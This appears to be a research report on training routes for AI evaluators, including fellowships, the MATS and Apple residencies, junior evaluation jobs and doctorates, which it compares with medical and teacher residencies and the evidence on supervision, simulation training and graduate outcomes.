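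ARENA spends one of its five weeks on evaluations. Participants practise threat modelling, generate test questions with language models, build agents and use Inspect, UK AISI's software library for evaluations. In the summer 2026 cohort, participants' average rating of their own competence in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of ten, and their confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 5.0 to 8.1. ARENA reported at the time that the autumn 2025 cohort's rating of its own competence rose from 4.2 to 7.0.

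These ratings measure confidence, and other answers in ARENA's 2026 survey give reasons for caution. Participants finished more confident in evaluations than in interpretability or reinforcement learning, the other specialist subjects. But some asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance, and felt that the exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. People who are unsure what a good evaluation looks like are poorly placed to judge how well they can design one.

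The participants also estimated that they could have learned the evaluation week's material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Only one of the 26 chose the evaluation week as a favourite. This could mean that evaluation is easy to learn, or that a week covers the tools but not the judgement, which is harder to teach and whose absence is harder to notice if nobody has shown it to you. The requests for baselines and significance fit the second explanation better. Several participants also wanted material on red-teaming.

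### Programmes that already call themselves residencies

In August 2026, MATS announced the MATS Residency, which will take up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months each. The first residents start in early 2027, so the programme has no results yet. It is for experienced researchers who have a substantial body of work and want a high degree of independence. According to MATS, residents will earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year and have no preset limit on computing. Paying 30 residents for a full year would therefore cost between $4.7 million and $8.6 million.

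MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three tracks for residents. Bridge helps experienced academics and professionals from other fields move into AI safety. Anchor gives independent researchers one to two years for a long project, and Incubation supports people starting a new research agenda and often an organisation to pursue it. None of the tracks is specifically for evaluators, although MATS lists evaluations and safety cases among the problems it wants residents to work on.

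Apple's residency in responsible AI and the human evaluation of AI systems runs from July 2026 to July 2027. The job listing, *AI and ML Resident, Responsible AI and Human Evaluation*, mentions coursework, mentorship from Apple's scientists and engineers, and publication in leading venues. The pay is $132,100 to $199,000. An AI system wrote the listing's summary, so it is weak evidence of what residents do each day.

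Neither programme has much in common with medicine beyond the name:

| | Medical residency | MATS Residency | Apple's residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | Patients in a hospital | A research agenda the resident proposes | Generative AI projects inside a company |
| Graded responsibility | Supervisors step back as the resident improves | High independence from the start | Close mentorship, with no stages in the listing |
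| Direct observation | Expected, though some supervisors neglect it | Reviews of submitted evidence, typically every 12 weeks | Mentorship, with no observation rule in the listing |
| Required case mix | A range of conditions and procedures | Set by the resident's own plan | Projects in several areas, with no required range in the listing |
| Exit assessment | Certification by a specialty board | Milestone reviews and a body of work | Publications, with no final assessment in the listing |

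Apple's residency probably comes closer to giving residents real cases, because they work inside a company that sells AI products. It is unclear from the listing whether they test those products or study research prototypes. MATS residents may get to work with state-of-the-art models, but they could complete the programme without ever evaluating a system that customers depend on.

The larger difference is in responsibility, because MATS selects people who can already work alone. MATS calls advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight" on its programme page, and explains elsewhere that they contribute mainly at milestones and do not supervise day to day. The Bridge track begins with an orientation week for newcomers to safety, but according to the announcement, the track is not for people new to research. The nearest equivalent in medicine would be a research sabbatical for a senior doctor.

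This arrangement suits MATS's purpose, because close supervision could discourage the unusual ideas that the programme hopes to fund. But if MATS residents do excellent work, that will be weak evidence about whether a supervised residency can turn beginners into competent evaluators.

At the end of each block, MATS residents submit a package of evidence, and a panel of staff and advisors judges them on demonstrated progress, not just a written update. A resident who stayed for two years would have about eight of these reviews. A residency for evaluators might be able to adopt the same review schedule, with the panel examining test plans, transcripts and reports.

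### Learning on the job

For now, a junior post at an organisation such as METR, Apollo Research or UK AISI is probably the closest thing to a residency in AI evaluation. New staff join teams that test models before or soon after release and report to people who will act on the findings. Some people reach these jobs through fellowships. Constellation lists METR and UK AISI among the employers of the first Astra cohort, and LASR Labs says the places its alumni have gone include UK AISI and Apollo.

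Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a former MATS fellow who says, in a testimonial that MATS published, that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He now mentors for MATS and has lectured in ARENA's evaluations week. His testimonial can't establish what he would have done without MATS, but his career shows how the same small group of people can be trainees, employers and teachers within a few years. That helps practical knowledge spread quickly, and may also spread blind spots.

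What recruits learn on the job depends on arrangements that are hard to judge from outside. UK AISI lists building a "world-class team" among its 2025 achievements, but that describes an ambition more than a training method. A funder who wants to build on these jobs would need to ask employers who reads a recruit's transcripts, how often a senior colleague watches a test being set up, and when a recruit may approve a result alone. Deadlines also affect what recruits learn, because a team with ten business days to test a model, as METR had for Mythos 5.1, may reasonably give the hardest tasks to people who need no teaching.

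### What universities can do better

The best argument for academic training is that current methods are weak. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since become Coefficient Giving, argued in early 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. If that is still true, trainees who learn to copy current practice will end up with the same inadequate tools. The field also needs people who can work out why a test is misleading and invent a better one, and universities have long trained people to do that.

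Evaluators need a deep grounding in methods because some of the best ideas for testing AI come from other fields. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton University told the workshop that aviation, nuclear and automotive engineers never certify a system on a single accuracy figure. Rabanser proposed assessing AI agents on four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. An evaluator who spends two years inside one developer's testing team may become very quick at running its existing tests without ever coming across the different ones in the engineering literature.

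Academics also have more freedom to publish, especially about models that outsiders can already examine. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, but a doctoral student who tests an openly available model needs no developer's permission and can publish every prompt so that others can check the work. The student would still have to accept restrictions to test an unreleased model.

Independence from developers is a related advantage. A lecturer on a university salary can fail a student's evaluation for being too kind to a developer, without worrying about the next contract. That independence is incomplete. Mason-Williams's capstone came from a collaboration with Microsoft Research, and universities often accept money or computing power from technology companies. They can also depend heavily on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving paid for the International Programme and also supports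 ARENA, so one funder's priorities shape both an academic course and a bootcamp.

Finally, a doctorate gives students time. A LASR team has 12 weeks to turn a question into a submitted paper, so it has good reason to avoid any test that would take a year to validate. A doctoral student can build such a test, discover that it measures the wrong thing and start again. The Cooperative AI fellow's environment for detecting collusion would be difficult to finish in a summer.

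AI changes faster than a student can finish a doctorate, which is a strong objection to spending years on one tool or model. ARENA says that leading techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months, and a student who began a thesis on a particular model in 2023 would have finished with results about a system few people still used. The objection is much weaker when the subject is statistics, experimental design or the study of what tests measure, which change slowly and apply to each new model. The Anchor track at MATS also gives researchers up to two years outside a degree, so universities are no longer the only places where they can spend years on research.

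The case for academic programmes is strongest for people who will design new tests or judge whether existing ones can be trusted, and weaker for people who will run established tests to a deadline. Most of the argument rests on reasoning about incentives and programme length, not on comparisons of graduates' work.

### Why papers and hires do not show what training added

Fellowships publish more figures about their graduates than the academic programmes do. The figures look impressive, but the fellowships turn most applicants away. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis of its admissions data from May 2026, reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for the summer cohort, an offer rate of 5.7 percent. About 5 percent of applicants finished ARENA's summer course, and the International Programme accepted fewer than 7 percent.

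People who pass such a filter would often have done well anyway, so the effect of training is the difference between graduates' success rate and the rate the same people would have had without it. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That figure is consistent with the programme having added 10 percentage points, if 65 percent of them would have found such work by another path, or 45 points, if only 30 percent would have.

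MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* provides some direct evidence of this selection effect. It used only fellows' applications to predict who would publish after the programme. In four cohorts, the model ranked a randomly chosen fellow who published above one who did not between 72% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the two cohorts with centralised review scores, the score for an applicant's earlier publications contributed most to the predictions. The samples were small, with between 21 and 87 fellows each, and the analysis tested the model on the same fellows used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Still, it is unsurprising that fellows who had already published were more likely to publish again.

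However, selection does not fully explain how well fellows perform. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with their mentors' ratings during the programme. The applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. The rest could reflect the mentor, the project, training, luck, or abilities that the application did not capture. The comparison also covers only admitted fellows, who resemble one another more than applicants as a whole do, so it probably understates how much ability at entry matters.

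MATS (2026) reports that scores on the coding test predicted who was admitted but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. Coding skill may matter little in these projects, or nearly everyone admitted may have been able to code well enough. In either case, a residency that chose its trainees mainly by such a test might reject people who would have done just as well.

Mentors' ratings come closer to measuring performance than a count of papers does, but they distinguish poorly between skills. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. The four scores were so closely correlated that they mostly reflected one overall impression, and the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in four cohorts. A mentor who likes a fellow's paper may mark the fellow up on everything. An employer could not tell from such ratings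 which fellows write good threat models or overlook broken tests.

Publication counts also depend on how long fellows have had to publish. In MATS's records, 31 of 33 fellows from one earlier cohort had at least one publication, compared with 12 of 87 from a recent cohort that had finished about six months before. Over 65 percent of fellows in Anthropic's programme have published, according to the current figure, while the University of Chicago's notice mentions an earlier cohort in which over 80 percent produced papers. The current figure may be lower partly because some recent fellows' work is not out yet, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the programme has got worse.

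Another weakness of hiring figures is that people can get jobs through reputation or contacts as well as skill. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, analysed by MATS, 32 respondents said better research or technical skill had made the difference to them, 30 credited a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, but the other three together received 75 mentions, and MATS concluded that alumni name skill less often than connections and credentials. Many alumni believe they learned something, but a good part of the benefit seems to come from being able to show employers a well-known name.

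Only 123 alumni answered the survey, and because they chose whether to respond, successful or grateful alumni are probably overrepresented. In its own analysis, MATS treats the survey results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

Six of ARENA's 26 participants finished the course with full-time positions in AI safety, but all six had their offers before it began. ARENA states this openly and attributes only two continuing applications directly to the participants' time there. Anthropic's figure of over 35 percent who joined the company is harder to interpret because the host is also the employer and so has a conflict of interest. The figure shows that Anthropic valued these people enough to hire them, but not whether an outside evaluator would have found them more competent than before.

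Most of these outcomes also measure something other than skill in evaluation. A fellow can publish a good paper on the inner workings of models without ever having planned a red-teaming exercise. Even a paper about evaluation shows what its writers achieved on a question they chose, with time to drop results that did not work out. An evaluator has to test whatever system they are given, even when the result is dull.

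A fairer estimate would compare participants with people who were similar at the start but did not attend. MATS put 63 applicants on a waiting list for its summer 2026 cohort after mentors had ranked them, so those who never received a place came very close to admission. Their papers and jobs over the next two years would be a far better benchmark for the programme than those of AI researchers in general.

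## How medical residency turns supervised work into independence

Unlike most AI safety fellowships, teaching hospitals have to decide which tasks each trainee may do alone, because letting a trainee work unsupervised too soon may harm a patient. US residency programmes must follow the rules of the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) to keep their accreditation. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) contains the current rules for all specialties, and each specialty adds further requirements.

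### One resident and one procedure

Suppose a resident in a three-year internal medicine programme has to learn to insert a central line, a thin tube that a doctor passes through the skin of the neck, chest or groin into a large vein, often to give drugs or monitor a very ill patient. The procedure is common and fairly dangerous. *Longitudinal trends using a point-of-care gelatin-based model* lists infection, bleeding, blood clots, a punctured artery and a collapsed lung among the complications, and identifies the number of failed attempts as their strongest predictor.

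Residents may begin on a simulator. *Reduction of central venous catheter associated blood stream infections* describes a policy that one academic medical centre introduced in September 2008. Before inserting their first catheter in a patient, residents had to practise in simulation and study a set of slides and a training video. They reviewed the slides and video again within a day of their second and third insertions. They had to insert at least five catheters under direct supervision at a given site on the body before they could work independently there.

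ACGME defines direct supervision as having the supervising physician physically present for the key parts of the patient encounter. Some specialties also let the supervisor watch through a live link. First-year residents must start under direct supervision. When a resident places a central line, for example, the supervisor can correct the angle of the needle or take over before a mistake injures the patient.

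After inserting five neck lines successfully, the resident in this example moves to indirect supervision for that procedure. The supervisor no longer watches in the room or on a screen, but must be immediately available to give advice and able to come and supervise directly. This independence applies only to lines in the neck, so the supervisor would return to the bedside for the resident's first chest line.

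Later, the resident works under what ACGME calls oversight, which means the supervisor reviews the procedure and gives feedback after the resident has finished. This is a large step, because the supervisor can still teach the resident but can no longer prevent errors. By now the resident may also be supervising first-year residents, which ACGME encourages as a recognition of progress.

Residents can move back to closer supervision, because ACGME requires supervision to match the patient's condition as well as the resident's ability. A third-year resident who inserts routine lines alone may need the attending in the room for a patient whose blood does not clot. Programmes must define when a supervisor has to be physically present and when a resident has to call one, and residents must know the limits of their authority. Throughout the three years, the attending remains ultimately responsible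 for the patient. Doctors practise without a supervisor only after they finish the programme and its director verifies that they are ready.

ACGME requires supervisors' assignments to last long enough for them to assess each resident and delegate the right amount of responsibility, although its common rules set no minimum number of days. An AI residency that moved trainees to a new supervisor for each short evaluation would have trouble meeting this requirement.

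ACGME has proposed requiring each programme to have a written policy on how it judges that a resident is ready for more independence, and on which procedures require direct supervision. The proposed revision of its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) keeps the three levels of supervision. ACGME posted it for comment in September, and it would take effect in July 2028.

### How a programme decides that a resident is ready

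Besides setting levels of supervision, a programme has to define the work it trusts a resident to do. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, introduced entrustable professional activities for this purpose in 2005. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* distinguishes these activities, which are pieces of work, from competencies, which are qualities of the learner such as clear communication or good technical skill. Most activities require several competencies at once.

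Inserting a central line safely, for example, takes manual skill, knowledge of anatomy, a conversation with the patient about the risks and the judgement to stop after repeated failures. A resident could score well on three of these and still be unsafe. A programme that assesses the whole activity asks supervisors how much help the resident needs to do it.

American paediatrics has 17 such activities, according to *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States*, which followed residents at 15 programmes over three academic years. One is managing patients with common acute illnesses. Supervisors usually rate their trust in a resident on a five-level scale. The table compares the paediatric version with the one in *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training*, which describes five levels as the most common arrangement.

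| Level | Common five-level scale | Scale in the paediatric study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes but does not do the task | Observes only |
| 2 | Does the task under direct, proactive supervision | Does the task with direct supervision and coaching |
| 3 | Does the task with help quickly available on request | Does the task with indirect supervision and discusses the case |
| 4 | Works with supervision from a distance or afterwards | Works with indirect supervision and may discuss selected complex cases |
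| 5 | Supervises more junior colleagues | Works without supervision |

The scales define the lowest levels the same way but differ on the highest. A paediatrician at level 5 can work alone, while a neurosurgeon at level 5 can also teach others. Anyone who borrows a scale for AI evaluation would therefore have to include each level's definition with its number.

Residency programmes also use Milestones, which describe how a resident's performance in a particular competency should develop during training. Paediatrics has 22 of them. Milestones help supervisors see which underlying ability is holding a resident back. If our resident keeps needing help with central lines, the Milestones might show whether the problem is technique or communication with the nurses.

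Many specialties require residents to log their cases, and some set minimum numbers. Emergency medicine, for example, has required 20 central lines. These minimums prevent programmes from graduating residents who have little experience with a common procedure, but a resident can meet them while repeating the same mistake. The 2008 policy's requirement of five supervised insertions was somewhat better in this respect, because residents had to demonstrate competence in front of a supervisor.

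Promotion should rest on more than one supervisor's judgement. ACGME requires teachers to observe residents directly, give frequent feedback and write an evaluation at the end of each assignment, or every three months if the assignment lasts longer than that. Programmes must also collect evaluations from several kinds of people, such as other residents, patients and nurses. A clinical competency committee with at least three teachers reviews all the evaluations at least twice a year, judges the resident's progress on the Milestones and advises the programme director. The director makes the final decision on promotion and must draw up a plan for any resident who is falling behind.

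Unlike a single mentor, the committee can notice that a resident does well with one supervisor and badly with four others, and its members can share the discomfort of failing a likeable colleague. However, it depends on what the supervisors wrote down. If nobody watched the resident insert a line, a committee of three has no more evidence about that skill than a single mentor would.

Programmes must also evaluate each teacher's work every year, using anonymous comments from residents, and give the teacher feedback. An outside specialty board examines the graduates, and ACGME uses their results to judge the programme. A programme's first-attempt pass rate must either reach 80 percent or be above the bottom 5 percent of programmes in its specialty. The proposed revision would also require at least 90 percent of eligible graduates to obtain certification within seven years. Judging programmes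 on these results gives them a reason to worry about residents whom their own supervisors have rated too generously, although a written exam can't show whether a resident inserts lines safely.

### How reliable those decisions are

On a busy ward, supervisors make most decisions about how far to trust a trainee quickly. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* reports that these daily decisions are often implicit and often guided by the needs of the service. In its example, a medical student takes the history of a 29-year-old patient with a cough, and the supervisor might sit in or just listen to the student's summary afterwards. If the patient were 49 and also had chest pain, the same supervisor might want to be in the room. Adjusting to the patient is reasonable, but a supervisor may also step back because the ward is short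 of staff. The trainee's log would then include independent work that nobody had judged the trainee ready for.

Formal decisions are meant to correct this. *Formal Versus Informal Judgments*, a study of teachers' experiences, reports that Dutch programmes in obstetrics and gynaecology have used them for more than ten years. Even there, supervisors must decide daily what a resident may do and how closely to watch, so a certificate of readiness can't replace their judgement about each patient. The other common failure is a programme that has the forms but not the observation, as the Canadian specialist complained in Healthy Debate.

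There are many studies of entrustable professional activities, but little strong evidence on whether they improve training. *Entrustable professional activities in medical education* (Fernandes, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 478 studies. Only 10 were randomised trials, and only 57 made the effects of introducing the activities a main focus. More than half were single-centre studies, and the reviewers rated the overall quality as modest. They could not pool the results because the study designs varied too much.

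The review also shows that measurement is unsettled. Ten Cate's five-level scale appeared in 69 studies, while 131 used another scale with several levels. Nearly half of the studies referred to improvements in learning or assessment, but that doesn't mean they all measured better care. Only 21 looked at whether the activities were worth their cost. For someone designing a residency, entrustable activities are a sensible way to describe the work and assign supervision, but there is much less evidence that they produce more competent doctors than a simpler scheme would.

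Some residents also graduate before they are ready. *Should temporary hemodialysis catheter insertion remain a requirement of nephrology residency training?* collects results on a similar catheter, which doctors use for temporary dialysis. In a 2012 survey, a third of Canadian trainees in kidney medicine felt they were not competent to insert it in the groin or neck. On simulators, only 17 percent of traditionally trained graduates in one study passed a checklist test, and in another none of 17 trainees did, although most had inserted such catheters in patients before.

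These figures are strong evidence that having done a procedure on real patients doesn't guarantee that a doctor does it well, though they could exaggerate the danger to patients because a checklist may fail a doctor who works safely in an unusual order. An AI residency could also treat experience as proof of skill if it counted the evaluations a trainee had taken part in. A trainee might make the same statistical error in ten evaluations, particularly if a colleague always corrected the report without telling them.

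### Whether the place of training matters

The best-known evidence that residency programmes differ in quality comes from obstetrics. In 2009, David Asch and colleagues published a study in the medical journal JAMA that used hospital records of 4,906,169 deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians who performed them had trained in 107 American residency programmes. The researchers grouped the doctors by programme and compared how often their patients had major complications. According to the medical news outlet MDedge, they looked at tears, haemorrhage, infections, blood clots and problems with surgery, and adjusted the rates for many characteristics of the patients, hospitals and doctors.

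Among women whose obstetricians trained in the worst fifth of programmes, 13.6 percent had a major complication, compared with 10.3 percent for the best fifth. The difference of 3.3 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.8 to 3.8) is about one extra complication in every 30 deliveries. Programmes whose graduates did badly on one kind of complication tended to do badly on the others too, so the ranking is less likely to be noise.

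A difference of this size would matter to any patient, but selection could explain it, just as it could explain the success of AI fellows. Asch acknowledges this in a brief on the research and adds that a patient choosing a doctor may have no reason to care whether the doctor's skill came from talent or training. A funder does have a reason to care, because it is paying for the training.

The researchers partly checked for selection by adjusting for the doctors' licensing exam scores, and the ranking of programmes barely changed. So the difference does not seem to come from some programmes admitting people who are better at exams. However, the best programmes may also select for steady hands or calm in an emergency, which a licensing exam doesn't measure. The result is suggestive evidence that training matters. It is much better evidence than the fellowships' publication and hiring rates,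 because it is based on the quality of graduates' later work.

The study also compared residencies only with one another, since every obstetrician in it had completed one. It therefore supports the claim that some residencies train doctors better than others, or at least have better graduates, but it doesn't show whether a residency is better than several more years at a university. A funder might conclude that the name "residency" guarantees little, since a third more patients had complications at the worst end of the range than at the best.

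Obstetrics is also unusually easy to study. The records contained about 1,190 deliveries for each doctor, and a haemorrhage or infection usually becomes known within days. An AI evaluator might complete only a few dozen evaluations in the same time, so ranking a residency's graduates this way would require tests with planted flaws or something similar.

### What the training costs patients and residents

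Each summer, American hospitals lose their most experienced residents and take on new ones who have just left medical school. Researchers disagree about whether this turnover harms patients, a possibility known as the July effect. Young and colleagues reviewed 39 studies in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2011 and found that the larger and better studies tended to show a rise in deaths, but the studies' methods differed too much to estimate the size of the effect reliably. A later, larger review by Zogg and colleagues covered about 30 years of research and found no difference in major outcomes.

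Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. A hospital that knows its residents are new will probably watch them more closely in July, so the death rate may stay flat only because supervisors do extra work. New residents in an AI programme would probably also need extra supervision, taking time their supervisors could otherwise spend testing models.

Residents work very long hours during their training. The ACGME allows up to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and scheduled shifts of up to 24 hours, plus up to four more hours for handing over patients and for education. Defenders of long shifts argue that residents learn more by following a patient through an illness and that information can be lost at each handover, while critics argue that tired doctors make mistakes.

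Two large trials tested part of this dispute. In FIRST, researchers randomly assigned 117 general surgery programmes to the standard limits or to flexible schedules, which kept the 80-hour week but dropped the limits on shift length and time off between shifts. Death or serious complications affected 9.1 percent of patients under flexible schedules and 9.0 percent under standard ones. In iCOMPARE, a similar trial with 63 internal medicine programmes, patients' 30-day death rate was no worse under flexible schedules. In that trial, first-year residents on flexible schedules were less satisfied with their education, but their programme directors were more satisfied.

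The trials are reassuring about patient safety but provide little support for the idea that longer shifts teach more. Both groups were residents working up to 80 hours a week, so the trials can't show how much a resident would learn in 40 or 50. An AI residency has no obvious reason to copy medical hours, since a model under test, unlike a patient, doesn't get worse overnight.

Hospitals may also be tempted to use residents as cheap labour, even where public money helps pay for the posts. ACGME says that tasks such as moving patients, drawing blood for routine tests and booking appointments crowd out learning, and it tells programmes not to rely routinely on residents for them. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be a trainee who spends a year labelling transcripts because the host has a backlog. Some of that labelling would be educational, but a residency would need to limit it.

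### Whether the practice has to be on real cases

The strongest evidence about how doctors learn procedures comes from training away from patients. *Use of a national continuing medical education meeting to provide simulation-based training* describes the method, called simulation-based mastery learning. Learners take a test on a simulator, then practise with feedback and retake the test until they reach a fixed pass mark. Unlike in an ordinary course, where everyone gets the same amount of time and leaves with different levels of skill, learners train for as long as they need to meet the same minimum standard.

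Barsuk, Cohen and Feinglass (2009) tested whether such training helped patients, in *Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*. Ninety-two residents in internal and emergency medicine learned to insert central lines on a simulator before they worked in the intensive care unit of an urban teaching hospital. After the trained residents arrived, the unit's rate of bloodstream infections fell 84 percent, from 3.20 to 0.50 for every 1,000 days that patients had a line in place.

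The study was observational, so something else could have caused the fall in infections. The unit had already introduced proven measures against infection, which makes a new checklist a less likely explanation. The researchers also compared the unit with another in the same hospital, which had 5.03 infections per 1,000 days. But that was an average for the whole study period, so it doesn't show whether infections were falling there too.

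The group then took the course to Mercy Hospital in Chicago. Residents' average score for placing lines in the neck rose from 35.5 percent before training to 93.0 percent after it. Infections in the intensive care unit fell from 20 in the 23 months before the course to 6 in the 21 months after it. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the reduction was 74 percent. With only 26 infections in total, the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 26 to 91 percent. Still, the result at a second hospital makes it less likely that the first was luck.

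Other hospitals have had less dramatic results. *Reducing central vein catheterization complications with a focused educational program* reports that a course for first-year residents cut catheter infections by 22 percent in a year but made no difference to mechanical complications, which include punctured arteries and collapsed lungs. An earlier study at the same hospital found that intensive care staff took the full set of precautions against infection in only 54.4 percent of procedures. Residents can learn the right steps on a simulator and still skip some on the ward.

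A randomised comparison is less open to these alternative explanations. *The effects of graduate competency-based education and mastery learning on patient care*, a review of 38 papers, describes one by Evans and colleagues. Ninety trainees received a lecture, a video and observed practice on a simulator. Another 95 learned the traditional "see one, do one, teach one" way, with five supervised insertions on patients. The simulator group succeeded on the first pass of the needle significantly more often. *Use of simulation-based mastery learning to improve the quality* (2009) notes that patients suffer less damage to their arteries and lungs when the doctor uses fewer passes.

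A 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, covering 14 studies, also found that simulation with repeated, focused practice produced much better clinical skills than traditional clinical education. In one paper in the review of 38, a four-hour course for 69 residents saved the hospital about $700,000 a year by preventing infections. Because the researchers compared the hospital with its own past, some of the savings may have come from other improvements.

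Jeffrey Barsuk, who led the central-line research, argues in an interview that residents cannot master the procedure just by treating patients, because they can't concentrate purely on learning and get too few chances to practise (Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine, *Training Designed at Feinberg Rolled Out at VA Medical Centers*, 2014). Barsuk helped to design the alternative training, so he is not neutral, but the trial and the poor test scores of experienced trainees also support his view.

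The evidence from simulators weakens the simplest argument for a residency, that people learn best by doing real work. Beginners seem to learn a well-defined skill better when they first practise where mistakes do no harm, with someone to correct them and a standard they have to meet. Many AI evaluation skills are well defined. A trainee can learn to isolate a test environment from the internet by practising on a deliberately misconfigured system, and to make a finding reproducible by giving the record to a classmate who tries to repeat it. A university could run both exercises and pass only those who met the standard. A university that did this might do better than a residency that left trainees to pick up these skills on live systems.

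However, none of these studies shows that someone could learn entirely on a simulator and then work alone. The residents who practised on simulators went on to insert lines in patients, in hospitals where senior doctors could help them. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies doctors in that field, encourages programmes to teach the procedure in simulation first and then through supervised practice on patients.

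Inserting a central line is also well suited to simulation, because experts know the correct steps and can list them. It is much harder to simulate the decision about whether a patient with vague symptoms can safely go home. Judging whether a developer's evidence justifies a safety claim is hard to simulate for a similar reason, since experts may disagree about the right answer even in hindsight. Trainees might still practise on old risk reports and compare their judgements with those of several reviewers. But nobody could set a pass mark for this exercise as confidently as for inserting a central line, where an instructor can see when the needle is in the wrong place.

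### What works, and what medicine takes for granted

The central-line studies are good evidence that practising a defined skill with feedback, until the learner reaches a fixed standard, improves that skill. Some also measured benefits to patients. The case for residency as a whole depends on the further assumption that the combination of real patients, long hours, gradual independence, committees and exams produces better doctors than other ways of spending those years would.

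Residency may well train doctors better than the same number of years of study would, since it is hard to imagine a surgeon becoming competent without operating on patients. But nearly every American doctor completes a residency, so researchers can't find a similar group who studied instead. A resident who works 60 hours a week for 48 weeks a year will work about 8,600 hours in three years, 18 times the 480 hours of the MATS winter programme. If a shorter AI residency copied the supervision levels and committees but not the hours, it might lose much of what makes the medical version effective, though a few hundred well-supervised hours might be enough for most of the skills, since the simulator courses took only a few hours.

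Medicine has not settled how long a residency should be. Emergency medicine programmes in the United States last three or four years, and a recent proposal would have made four the standard. According to *Program Requirements Approved by the ACGME Board of Directors*, a notice from CORD, the organisation for directors of these programmes, the ACGME board rejected the proposal because it wanted more data on the change, which a pilot will now collect.

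## What happened when other professions compared residencies with academic preparation

Researchers can compare training routes more easily for teachers than for doctors, because a school district may hire people from a residency, a university course and a short alternative programme in the same summer, and their pupils all take the same tests.

A teacher residency usually combines a year in an experienced teacher's classroom with courses that lead to a teaching licence. The Learning Policy Institute's *Teacher Residencies* cites an estimate that more than 440 such programmes were operating in the United States by the 2023–24 school year.

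### The Boston Teacher Residency

The Boston Teacher Residency, which began in 2003, follows the medical model fairly closely. Residents spend four days a week in a mentor's classroom for a year. They gradually take over more of the teaching and usually share it with the mentor in the second half of the year. They earn a master's degree from the University of Massachusetts Boston and receive a stipend of just over $10,000. In return, they commit to teaching in the city for three more years or repaying up to $10,000 in tuition.

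Papay, West and colleagues (2011), in *Does Practice-Based Teacher Preparation Increase Student Achievement?*, compared the programme's graduates with other new teachers in Boston's public schools. They used a value-added model, which tries to separate a teacher's effect on test scores from everything else that affects them. In simplified form, the model is:

score = f(last year's scores) + β × R + teacher's experience + pupil, class and school characteristics + error

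R is 1 if the teacher came through the residency and 0 if not, so β is the average difference between residency graduates and other teachers with the same experience. β is in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread.

In maths, the residency graduates did worse overall (β = -0.05). They trailed by 0.09 in their first year, equivalent to about two months of teaching, and by slightly less in their second and third years. By their fourth and fifth years, they were ahead of other teachers with the same experience by 0.07, and they also outperformed the district's veteran teachers. In English, the two groups did not differ significantly at any stage.

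The reversal in maths is encouraging, but the result for the later years comes from only 11 teachers. The analysis of test scores covers about 50 graduates in each subject, roughly a fifth of the total, because it required test scores from the same pupils in two consecutive years. The overall gap in maths almost disappeared when the researchers controlled for each pupil's fixed characteristics, although the pattern of a poor start and later improvement remained.

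The difference in retention is clearer. Three-quarters of the residency's graduates were still teaching in Boston in their fifth year, compared with about half of all new teachers. The three-year commitment probably helped, but graduates did not leave in large numbers when it ended.

Papay and colleagues simulated a district that staffed 50 classrooms with only residency graduates and another 50 with only other new teachers. The residency classrooms did worse in maths at first and moved ahead after the fourth year. In the long run, their pupils gained about 0.04 standard deviations more each year. But this projection also relies on the 11 teachers.

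The residents' poor start is surprising, because they had just spent a year in a classroom. Their mentors raised scores more than other Boston teachers did, so poor mentors don't seem to be the reason. Papay and colleagues suggest that residents may have relied on the mentor's control of the class and never learned to establish their own. An AI residency could have the same problem if trainees always joined evaluations that a senior colleague had already designed.

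The later improvement is also hard to attribute to the residency. Individual teachers improved, so it does not seem to come from weak graduates leaving. But the study can't separate the effect of the training year from those of recruitment, selection and the coaching graduates received afterwards. New York's Teaching Fellows, who had no residency year, similarly had slightly worse results at first and improved faster later. Perhaps both programmes attracted people who learn quickly on the job.

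The study also does not cleanly compare practice with academic study, because the residents took a master's degree alongside their placement and the other new teachers had come to Boston through various routes.

### Later studies of teacher residencies

Results from other places are mixed. Chalkbeat's *Yearlong residencies for teachers are the hot new thing in teacher prep* describes preliminary research from Denver, where residency graduates were also less effective in maths than other new teachers. Marty West, a researcher on the Boston study, told Chalkbeat that the enthusiasm for residencies was amazing given how little evidence supported them.

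Texas has produced better results. Bastian, Fuller and Otte (2024) found that first-year teachers who had completed a paid residency were about as effective in maths as other first-year teachers. Accounts of the reading result differ. *Paid Teacher Residencies in Texas* (2024), a Texas Education Agency presentation to school superintendents, reports that the former residents were much more effective in reading than other first-year teachers and matched fifth-year teachers. A research summary says only that they were "as effective in reading", which could be a much smaller claim. The agency has reason to prefer the stronger version, since Texas has invested over $100 million in residencies.

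The Learning Policy Institute also cites research from Texas in which pupils of residency-trained teachers gained 2.5 more months of learning in maths and 3 more months in reading than pupils of an average new teacher. However, the Texas Education Agency reports that 34 percent of newly hired teachers in 2024 had no certification, so residency-trained teachers could outperform the average new teacher without outperforming graduates of a good university course.

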